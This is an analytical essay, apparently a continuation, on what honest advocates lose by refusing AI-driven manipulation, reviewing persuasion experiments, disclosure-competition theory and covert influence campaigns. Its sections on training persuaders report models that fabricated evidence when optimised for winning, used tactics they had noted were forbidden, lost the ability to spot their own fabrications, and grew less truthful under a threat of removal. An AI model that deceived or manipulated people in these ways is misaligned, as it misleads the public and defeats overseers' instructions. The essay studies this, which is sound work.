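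In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking had about three times as much effect as promotion on what people would post. The gap was just as large among participants whose own belief had not moved in the AI's direction. They may have worried about looking foolish if they passed on something false.

This could mean that honest advocates give up less persuasive power than the belief scores suggest, because people seem readier to repeat a true case than a false one. But conspiracy theories carry a stigma that most political claims do not, so someone who hesitates to tell friends that the moon landing was a hoax may still repeat a false figure about immigration or tax.

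Debunking also produced large changes of mind more often. In the first study, it moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. This difference matters if people act only once they are fairly sure, and an average can hide it.

### If lying helps only the side that is wrong

The results for standard GPT-4o can be applied to two imaginary rival campaigns, one of which has the truth on its side. If both may invent evidence, the truthful campaign has 13 points of persuasive power and the false one has 12. If neither may, the truthful campaign leads by 11 to under 5. If only the truthful campaign holds back, it gives up only 2 of its 13 points and trails by 11 to 12.

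The earlier example was much harsher on restraint, because a lone manipulator won nine times in ten whether it was right or wrong. Suppose instead that manipulation does nothing for the side that is right. The right side wins 75% of the time against an honest rival and 50% of the time against a manipulative one, whatever methods it uses itself. For an advocate who is 70% sure of being right, the chances that the right values win are now:

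| What the two sides do | How to work it out | Chance that the right values win |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | assumed | 0.75 |
| Only your side manipulates | 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.675 |
| Only your side restrains itself | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 | 0.575 |
| Both manipulate | assumed | 0.50 |

Restraint is now better whatever the rival does. This holds even for an advocate who is 99% sure of being right, because manipulation changes the result only when the advocate is wrong. An advocate who just wanted to win might still manipulate, in case theirs is the weaker position.

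The evidence doesn't fully support this version. Costello and colleagues measured changes on a belief scale, not votes. People who had heard an AI promote a theory later talked to a second AI that corrected the first one's false claims, so the two never competed directly. The theories were also nearly all false, which made the evidence unusually one-sided. In most political disputes, both sides can cite facts that support them.

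### More claims, and fewer of them true

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain talked to AI models about 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies. The most persuasive strategy, offering plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the bare instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

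Persuading with facts and evidence suits honest advocates, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it had other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across everything they tested.

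The inaccurate claims may be a by-product, though. A model that makes many claims is likely to get more of them wrong, and it may persuade people through the number of claims, not the errors. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this tested only a small increase in lying. Training models to copy earlier successful conversations made them about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

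A rough calculation suggests that inaccurate claims add little persuasive power when an advocate has enough accurate ones to make. The most persuasive combination made about 22 checkable claims in each conversation, of which six or seven were inaccurate. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. An advocate who cut the inaccurate claims without replacing them would therefore lose about 2 of the 16 points, and one who replaced them with accurate claims might lose nothing. The estimate is crude because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing strategies, and nobody tested the effect of removing claims.

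### Guilt, fear and false urgency

Manipulation also includes tactics that need no false statement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, social pressure and false urgency. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics with one group, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation with the other. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

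In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of the tactics in 30% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 9% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or got them to agree to sign a petition. In other tests, the version instructed to manipulate strengthened more people's existing leanings about the investment and reversed more people's preferences about the supplements. It did not make people significantly more willing to stake money on their investment plan.

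Some tactics may even have backfired. Participants were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to adopt it in conversations that disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. The model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, so these results don't show that guilt puts people off. But if the pattern holds, the ombudsman campaign could drop its granddaughter message without losing persuasive power, though it might lose some by refusing to vilify opponents.

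The gentler version hid its goal, argued for one side and still used some of the tactics, so it was not an honest advocate either. Akbulut and colleagues were therefore comparing more manipulation with less, and they found that the extra manipulation often made no measurable difference.

### What it costs to refuse AI

A group that uses only human persuaders, and no AI, gives up more persuasive power than one that only refuses to lie. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, the AI changed opinions more than any group of human persuaders in the study.

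| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points in that experiment, so a campaign that replaced it with elite debaters would lose about a third of each conversation's effect, or nearly two-thirds if it used ordinary volunteers. The campaign would also reach far fewer people, since few campaigns could afford a debater for every voter.

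The AI also raised more money in a separate experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

A group with good evidence therefore gives up roughly four to eight points per conversation by refusing to use AI, and perhaps two or none by refusing to lie. For a group with a false claim, the two losses may be similar. These figures come from different countries, topics and scales, so they support only a rough comparison. The AI models in these contests were instructed to provide information, but some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A group that insisted on accuracy would have to choose its model carefully and might lose a little of AI's advantage.

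The speed and length of an AI's replies are a harder problem for a scrupulous group. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation of around 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. Honest persuasion means giving people reasons they can check, and nobody can check reasons at that rate. If accurate claims made that fast bypass people's judgment, an honest group should slow its AI down. It would then lose about 4 points, more than it would lose by giving up lies. There is some evidence against this worry, because opinions that people form without much thought usually fade sooner, but the AI's influence faded no faster than that of the human persuaders.

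In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. A manipulator's gain from one conversation probably shrinks in the same way, so it matters most if the decision comes soon afterwards or if the manipulator can keep coming back.

### Does reasoned debate favour whoever is right?

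In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because he thought people who are right can present stronger evidence, cite more experts and appeal to more compelling moral principles. He also set minimum standards for a real debate. Two people must talk directly and willingly, respect each other, accept that they might be wrong, stick to an agreed subject and have no audience cheering them on.

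A private conversation with an AI about one conspiracy theory meets most of these standards. It is two-way, voluntary and usually polite, and nobody is watching, but the AI is instructed to reach a fixed conclusion. In the first two studies by Costello and colleagues, debunking did not beat promotion on average, though it should have if detailed argument favoured the truth by itself. With GPT-4o, debunking did better only when the researchers restricted what the model could say. In the fourth study, where newer models were allowed to invent evidence, debunking did far better than promotion with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theories anyway, and somewhat better with Gemini, but not with Claude or Grok.

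Alexander's claim seems to hold for arguments from true premises, but not reliably for arguments that merely look factual. He wrote that logic "can only prove things that are true" when people do it properly, but listeners who cannot check the premises cannot tell whether it was done properly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied. An honest side therefore cannot count on the audience to notice when its rival makes things up, and the accuracy of the debate depends on the persuaders or on someone who checks them.

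These results give some support to the earlier model's assumptions. An even contest looks reasonable when both sides manipulate, and so does a better-than-even chance for the right side when both are honest. The results do not show that this chance is 75%, or that it would be the same for every kind of question.

Alexander later qualified his position in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He argues that on some questions the easy arguments point one way and the difficult ones the other, so a moderate amount of debate can lead people away from the truth. For example, he would like to pay members of Congress a million dollars a year to attract better candidates and reduce corruption. He estimates that this and similar raises for senior officials would cost about $2 per person and could easily pay for themselves. But he expects to lose that argument on Twitter to anyone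 who asks why millionaires should get more while single mothers starve on the minimum wage.

In a case like this, an honest side might lose even if its rival told no lies. AI could help, because a model that writes 300 words at a time has room for the difficult argument, and someone who would never read an essay on congressional pay might ask it questions. It is less certain that people will have such conversations without being paid.

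### Rival persuaders, and questions of value

In all the conversations described so far, each participant heard from one persuader at a time. A real public hears from both sides, and a truthful rival might expose a lie or supply facts missing from a true but misleading argument. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, came closer to these conditions by running 4,140 debates before panels of three jurors. Claude Opus 4.7 argued for the true answer to a factual question, and one of six models argued for the false answer. The instructions to the model defending the false answer ranged from forbidding manipulation to openly permitting it.

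Permission to manipulate made almost no difference to how much the jurors changed their beliefs. Their prior beliefs mattered about eight times as much. This could mean that an honest opponent cancels out manipulation, or that the models did not manipulate much more when they had permission. Zaman and colleagues scored the debates by changes in belief, not by the tactics used, so we can't tell which from the scores. The jurors were AI models too, and people may be easier or harder to fool.

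A contest over ultimate values would differ from all of these experiments because fact-checking cannot settle questions such as whether people who do not yet exist matter as much as people alive today. A truth constraint would exclude few arguments on either side, so giving up lies might weaken neither side much, but it would not give the better view the advantage that debunkers had. The outcome would depend more on emotional appeals and selective omission, and it is much less clear how much persuasive power an advocate would lose by giving those up.

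Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, offer a little evidence on moral questions. They asked four AI models for their views on dilemmas such as whether to break a promise or break the law, and kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated these questions before another AI model as judge, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when a different model compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' views, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. The judge also tended to choose the same answer to a question whoever argued for it. Models with similar training may have similar moral leanings, so a debater that defended its own view may often have been defending the judge's view too.

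## Does competition make persuaders more honest or less?

People in politics and law have long argued that rivals keep each other honest because each side exposes what the other hides, and economists have proved versions of this claim. If it holds, an honest group has less to fear from manipulators. But when researchers train AI models to win over an audience, the models often become less truthful, even when told to be accurate.

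### How rivals can force out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied persuaders who can keep quiet but cannot lie, because the audience can verify whatever they disclose. Take the ombudsman's ten delayed laws, of which six came back better and four died. Suppose the campaigns for and against the ombudsman both have the audit and neither can forge any of it:

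1. Supporters publish the six successes, because each one helps their case.
2. Opponents publish the four failures for the same reason.
3. Voters who read both sides see all ten results, although neither campaign wanted them to.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the general result that if, whatever the truth is, at least one persuader wants it known, then all of it comes out in the only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone.

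A suspicious audience might not need the second campaign. If supporters publish only six results out of ten, voters can assume that the other four went badly. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the audience is sophisticated and well informed, but that it is not generally enough for other audiences. When the persuaders' interests are strongly opposed, the audience has less to work out for itself.

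Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested this reasoning on 173 people in a laboratory. A sender received a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. Senders earned more when a receiver guessed a high number. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it. A sender with a 5 gains by doing so, so receivers should take silence to mean 4 or less. A sender with a 4 should then reveal it too, and so on down to 2.

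When two senders competed for the receiver's preference, they revealed 41% of their 2s and 85% of their 3s, compared with 25% and 71% for lone senders. Receivers did better under competition because senders told them more, not because they got better at guessing what silence meant. This is encouraging for anyone who doubts that the public will become more sceptical.

### When competition hides information

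Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that competition can suppress information even if nobody lies. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can publish a test that tells patients whether its own drug will work for them, or publish nothing. The table gives each company's share of all patients, with company A's first:

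| | B publishes nothing | B publishes its test |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| A publishes its test | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If only B publishes, 80% of the undemanding patients learn that B's drug won't work for them and buy A's instead, which gives A 40% of all patients. Each company therefore does better by publishing nothing, whatever the other does, although both would sell more if both published than if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither company publishes and patients learn nothing.

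Now suppose each company can also test its rival's drug. Company A can raise its share from 25% to 40% by publishing a test of B's drug, and B can then recover from 20% to 34% by publishing a test of A's, which makes all the information public. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed to reveal no less than collusion, whatever the persuaders' interests, only if each of them could alone supply any information that all of them could supply together.

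This gives an honest movement a reason to investigate its rivals and publish what it finds. If each side agreed to describe only its own merits, the public might know less.

### Several biased advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to conversations with AI. Its example is a doctor who consults models built by drug companies. Each model's goals include good treatment for patients but also getting the doctor to prescribe its owner's drug.

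Suppose there are two such models, and each scores an outcome as the patient's benefit, plus 2 if the doctor prescribes its owner's drug. Whichever drug the doctor chooses, the average of their scores is the patient's benefit plus 1. The extra 1 is the same for both drugs, so the average ranks them by the patient's benefit alone, which matches the doctor's interests even though neither model's score does.

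The general condition is that the user's interests must lie close to some weighted average of the advisers' interests, apart from a constant like the extra 1. Call the largest remaining gap ε. If a single unbiased adviser could lead the user to her best choice, then in any equilibrium she does as well with the biased advisers as with the unbiased one, give or take 2ε. The proof is short:

1. In equilibrium, no adviser can gain by switching to the way an unbiased adviser would behave.
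2. Such a switch would have the same effect whoever made it, because the user would learn her best choice and take it.
3. Since the switch would not benefit any adviser, it would not raise the weighted average of their interests either.
4. That average matches the user's interests to within ε, so the switch could not help her by more than 2ε. She must already be doing nearly as well as she would with an unbiased adviser.

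Competition cannot correct a bias that all the advisers share. If the best treatment might be no drug, the average of the two models' interests includes a bonus of 1 for prescribing either drug and none for prescribing neither. The theorem then guarantees only that the doctor loses no more than 1 unit of patient benefit. Similarly, if every movement that could afford AI advisers favoured people alive today, no mixture of their interests would give future people enough weight.

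Collina and colleagues found some support for the condition in survey data. Across a wide range of questions, the best mixture of several models' opinions came closer to a person's opinions than any single model's did. A suitable mixture may therefore exist, but this doesn't show that the companies behind the models would compete as the theorem requires.

### What the theorems assume

These results do not all use the same assumptions, but an optimist about public debate would need most of the following:

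- The audience can verify claims, or at least knows how each persuader behaves and can interpret what it hears accordingly.
- People hear every side before they decide. In one version of the theorem on AI advisers, the user instead tries out every adviser and then relies on the best.
- Nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages, which Gentzkow and Kamenica point out as an assumption of their model.
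- Persuaders can obtain and publish the relevant facts cheaply, including facts that hurt their rivals.
- Each important fact helps somebody who is able to publish it.

AI makes several of these less likely to hold. A model can make claims faster than a listener can check them, and someone who talks to one persuasive chatbot may never hear from its rival. Making things up also takes little effort, and none of the results so far shows what happens when persuaders can lie to people who cannot check.

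### Training models on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied persuaders that learn from success. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and keep to the source material.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the message the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message.

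They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each task. GPT-4o compared the messages with the source material and flagged any that misrepresented it. The table shows the results for the second version, which usually won more support. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against the untrained model.

| Task and model | Gain, in points | Messages flagged as false, before and after | Relative change |
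|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The share of campaign statements flagged as populist also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

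The relative changes make the problem look larger than it was. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, but GPT-4o still detected none in about 95% of them. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. In their summary, El and Zou pair a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined only by traits such as age, education and income. Training again increased support, populism and misleading sales pitches. But disinformation did not rise on average in the campaign statements, and it fell in the social media posts for three of the four combinations of model and training method.

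El and Zou tested one trained model on real people, who preferred its sales pitches to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. So the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated audiences, although this doesn't show that people were responding to the false claims.

False claims can explain only part of the gains. Training added disinformation to about 3 in every 100 of Qwen's social media posts. Even if the disinformation turned every one of those posts from a certain loser into a certain winner, it would account for only 3 of the 7.5 points. A group that could remove the falsehoods and keep everything else the model had learned would keep most of the gains.

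### Drifting into manipulation

The payoff model treated manipulation as a decision, but in El and Zou's experiment nobody decided to lie, and the instructions forbade lying. A campaign that promised to stay honest could likewise become dishonest without anyone deciding to, if it kept adjusting its AI to win more signatures or donations. Its staff would see the results improve and might never learn that dishonesty was the reason.

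Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small AI model played the prosecutor and had to convince another AI model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it made something up. They trained the prosecutor with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, they rewarded it only for moving the juror towards conviction.

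When the juror began with a 10% belief in conviction, the untrained prosecutors raised it by 49 points (Qwen3-4B) and 37 points (Qwen3-8B). After training, both raised it by 86 points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models became pushier, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". They also fabricated more in two unrelated tasks, promoting a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

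Honest tactics such as logical appeals were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising their own fabrications when asked whether a claim was true, so a group can't rely on asking its model whether it has been honest.

Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- Instructions that defined acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced misconduct at first, and examples of clean persuasion reduced it further. Most of the benefit faded once the models trained for success. Some models noted in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden, and then used it.
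- Training the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.
- Deducting reward for each unacceptable tactic cut the number of such tactics by more than half. But the prosecutors' effect on the juror grew by only about 27%, whereas training for success alone had increased it by about 75% for the smaller model and 130% for the larger.
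- The best compromise combined instructions, clean examples from a stronger model (GPT-5.4-mini) and penalties. It cut unacceptable tactics by 72% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger, while their effect on the juror grew by 31% and 48%.

So a group that trains its AI to show restraint will have a less persuasive AI than a rival that doesn't. The disadvantage may be smaller for a group with a good case. These prosecutors had to seek a conviction in every trial, however weak the evidence, and the penalties covered pressure and coercion as well as lies. Penalties worked better against coercion than against distortion, which suggests that false and misleading claims will be harder to train out.

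### Rival elites and cheap persuasion

Competition can also fail to favour the truth even when nobody has to lie. In Kunievsky's model of elites who pay to shift public opinion, moving people towards a policy costs as much as moving them away from it, so the better policy has no advantage.

In this model, a single elite tends to push the public towards an even split, because it doesn't know which policy it will want next and a small shift in a divided public can produce a majority for either. It has a reason to build the kind of majority described earlier, too large to be worth overturning, only when it faces a rival.

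Cheaper persuasion makes such a majority harder to build. In the earlier example, winning was worth the cost of a 10-point shift, so a 60–40 majority was safe. If the cost rises with the square of the shift, as in Kunievsky's simulations, and persuasion becomes four times cheaper, the rival will pay for a 20-point shift, and a majority must be at least 70–30 to be safe. If persuasion becomes more than 25 times cheaper, even a unanimous public isn't safe. The elites then have no way to deter each other, and opinion returns to an even split that whoever is in power can tip.

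### What decides the outcome

Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, considers two persuaders who know the truth and want opposite decisions from the same audience. The audience learns everything if they cannot lie, and nothing if lying takes no effort and loses them no credibility. If bigger lies take more effort or lose more credibility, each persuader sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the audience sometimes makes the wrong choice. When the two are evenly matched, the audience follows whichever makes the more extreme claim.

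AI makes it easier to invent evidence, which moves the contest towards the case where nobody learns anything, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the credibility liars lose when they are exposed. Vaccari also finds that when lying becomes harder or riskier for one persuader, the other reveals more information too. An honest group that made lying riskier for itself, for instance by publishing every message its AI sends, might lead its rival to reveal more of the truth. But the model assumes the audience knows how hard or risky lying is for each side, and a real public may not notice that one campaign has made lying riskier for itself.

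Whether a rival can answer also matters. El and Zou's simulated audience chose between messages, but no competitor could point out that the watch case might not be silicone. The Old Bailey experiment had a prosecutor and a juror but no defence lawyer. Both experiments left out the mechanism that forces out the truth in Milgrom and Roberts's theory, so they do not refute it. They model a persuader who talks to people with no rival present and learns from what works, which is probably how a campaign would use a chatbot. Zaman and colleagues' AI-judged debates did include an honest opponent, and permission to manipulate made almost no difference in them.

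Rivals who can answer each other may still become less truthful if winning is all that counts. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four leading AI models debated in a group. In some debates, their instructions warned that only one could win and the losers would be removed from the platform. On social questions with no agreed answer, this warning reduced the factual accuracy of their claims from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Boasting, inflammatory language and similar behaviour increased more than fourfold. On questions with a correct answer, such behaviour was much rarer and accuracy fell only from 24% to 20%.

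A neutral judge who commented on the quality of each contribution brought accuracy on the social questions back up to 0.36, still well below its level without the threat. The same judge halved accuracy on the questions with a correct answer, perhaps because the debaters became less willing to guess. The first result is more relevant to a contest over values, because even a judge who can't say which values are right can make it less rewarding to invent facts in their support.

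## What does manipulation cost the side that uses it?

Manipulation can hurt the group that uses it even when no rival or judge responds. Its audience may stop trusting it, voters may punish it, and its own members may start to deceive one another. In the earlier model, these losses made up the private cost c, which was 2 points. Restraint would have left the group better off only if c had been above 7.

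It takes much less to deter a side with good evidence from lying. Allowing an AI to lie helped it promote conspiracy theories much more than it helped it debunk them. The gain in debunking was so small that almost any harm to the liar would cancel it. A small harm is therefore least likely to deter the groups that gain most from lying.

### Losing the audience's trust

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people stop listening to an adviser that keeps misleading them. In the most demanding of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then answered five of the questions again with an AI adviser. About half the students could discuss each question with the adviser for up to five minutes,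 and the rest saw only a one-line hint.

For some students, the adviser argued for the right answer to each of the first four questions. For others, it argued for the wrong answer every time. Half the students saw the correct answer after each round, and half never did. The fifth question was always one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it talked students out of something they had got right:

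| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

A bad record reduced the adviser's influence by more than two-thirds, but only when students could see its mistakes. When they could not, the adviser that had always been wrong was even slightly more influential, though with about 50 students in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

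Exposure did less damage when people had no firm view of their own. An earlier experiment ended with a question the student felt unsure about. An adviser that had just been visibly wrong four times still persuaded 61% of students, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. When students did not see the correct answers, the unreliable adviser persuaded 89% and the reliable one 90%. These students rated the unreliable adviser as making more errors, but they followed it about as often.

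An advocate of values seldom faces the test in the table's first row. No outcome will ever show whether people who do not yet exist matter as much as people alive today, so the audience never sees errors that would count against a manipulator or successes that would count in favor of an honest advocate. Many people have also never thought about such questions, which makes them more like the unsure students than the confident ones. Jones and colleagues are unsure whether their results extend to politics and ethics, where people's views can be part of their identity.

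### Can a record on facts stand in for a record on values?

An honest movement could try to earn trust on questions that do have answers. The ombudsman campaign, for example, could publish its forecasts of which delayed laws will come back better, and let the auditors score them. The experiments offer some support for this, because a record on four questions changed how people treated a fifth on a different topic. But all five were questions of fact, and nobody tested whether a record on physics puzzles affects trust in a moral argument.

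If trust does carry over, it will help manipulators too. The 67% in the table are people who made a mistake by following a reliable adviser. A campaign could report every statistic correctly for years, then use the trust it had earned to mislead people on a question whose answer nobody can check. It could even do this by paltering, which misleads people with true statements and so keeps the campaign's factual record accurate.

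A factual record is also weak evidence of motive. Students who had seen the adviser fail every time thought honest error was about as likely as the true explanation, which was that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers. A manipulator can therefore claim incompetence, and an honest group that makes mistakes may lose as much trust as one that lies.

A good record may help human advocates less than it helps AI. In the last experiment, an AI adviser that had been right every time persuaded 90% of people on the final question, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers often gave poor explanations even when arguing for the right answer, and so got little credit for being right.

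Trust mostly started high and fell, so an honest adviser's main advantage was keeping the trust that a dishonest one lost. Dishonest advisers lost it within minutes because participants saw the correct answer right after each conversation. Political feedback is slower and often comes from a rival whom the audience also distrusts. Each experiment lasted a single session, so nobody knows how long the distrust would have lasted. Distrust also attaches to a name, so a well-known charity can't easily escape it, but someone who runs fake accounts can open new ones.

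### Do voters punish deception?

People disapprove of manipulation. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, asked 1,199 Americans about fifteen ways campaigns use AI. In 68% of responses, people said that attacking an opponent with deepfakes (fake but realistic video or audio) violates norms, compared with 48% for using AI to allocate a campaign's resources.

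This disapproval did not hurt the party responsible. In an experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones. Partisans agreed that their own side had broken a norm, but rated their party as favourably as people who had read nothing. Opponents and independents did not rate the party lower either, and further tests ruled out any substantial change.

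Opinion about AI did change. In a separate experiment, 38% of people who had read about deceptive campaigns wanted an immediate stop to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing. Jungherr and colleagues point out that parties can in this way shift the harm from deception onto others. In the terms of the earlier model, the damage is common rather than private. An honest movement that relied on AI to talk with voters could lose its best tool because of a rival's deepfakes.

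A real scandal might do more harm than a short description in a survey, especially if it stayed in the news for weeks. Voters may also need an acceptable alternative, like the bystander who gained from the attacks in Galasso and colleagues' experiment. An American partisan who is disgusted with one party has only one other serious option, and usually dislikes it more.

### The penalty for being open

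Honest campaigns face a backlash of their own. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named an issue that mattered to them, and then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them about it. The description said whether the campaign meant to inform or to persuade, and whether the conversation would be with a person or a chatbot. The table shows how much each feature shifted people's ratings on seven-point scales:

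| Rating | Persuading, not informing (US, UK) | Chatbot, not person (US, UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87, +0.79 | +0.19, +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50, −0.57 | −0.58, −0.55 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42, +0.56 | +0.38, +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38, +0.40 | +0.55, +0.48 |

None of these campaigns deceived anyone, but people rated them lower for admitting that they wanted to persuade and that they used AI. A manipulator who poses as a neutral human volunteer avoids both penalties until someone finds out. In Britain, using a chatbot hurt an organisation's image more when the organisation offered only information than when it tried to persuade.

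These penalties are moderate, about half a point on most of the scales, and they apply before the conversation starts. They may not keep people away, since using a chatbot made no measurable difference to people's willingness to take part and the intention to persuade reduced it only slightly. Participants were also judging a campaign they disagreed with, and might have been kinder to one on their own side. Still, the backlash gives a group choosing between open and covert methods a reason to choose covert ones. Whether that would serve the group's own interests depends on how well hidden persuasion works and what happens when people discover it.

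### Two covert campaigns that came to light

In the summer of 2022, Twitter and Meta removed networks of accounts that had used false identities to promote American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. They gave data on the accounts to Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. The resulting report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), describes campaigns that ran for almost five years and used invented people with computer-generated faces, sham news outlets and petitions.

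The posts drew little response, with the average tweet receiving 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers, and some of the pages had probably bought theirs. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a link to the US military. Two videos from the sham outlets reached hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook, but one was a non-political news clip about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

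Likes and retweets don't measure belief, and the open accounts may have had other advantages. Still, concealment seems to have helped these campaigns very little. Their operators had to find a new audience for each false identity, whereas an open organisation can build on the audience it already has. Conversational AI could change this, because a chatbot posing as a volunteer doesn't need followers if it can argue well for ten minutes.

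The second case did more obvious harm. The US military used fake accounts to attack Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines from spring 2020 to mid-2021, according to a Reuters investigation published by TimesLIVE as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). Chinese officials had earlier suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier had brought Covid-19 to Wuhan, so the campaign was partly retaliation in kind. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts aimed at the Philippines. The military used other accounts to tell Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that China's vaccine contained pork gelatin, which its maker denied.

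The fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts, or whether anyone died because of them. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million. But many Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since a scare over a dengue vaccine several years earlier, so it is impossible to say how much the campaign added to that distrust.

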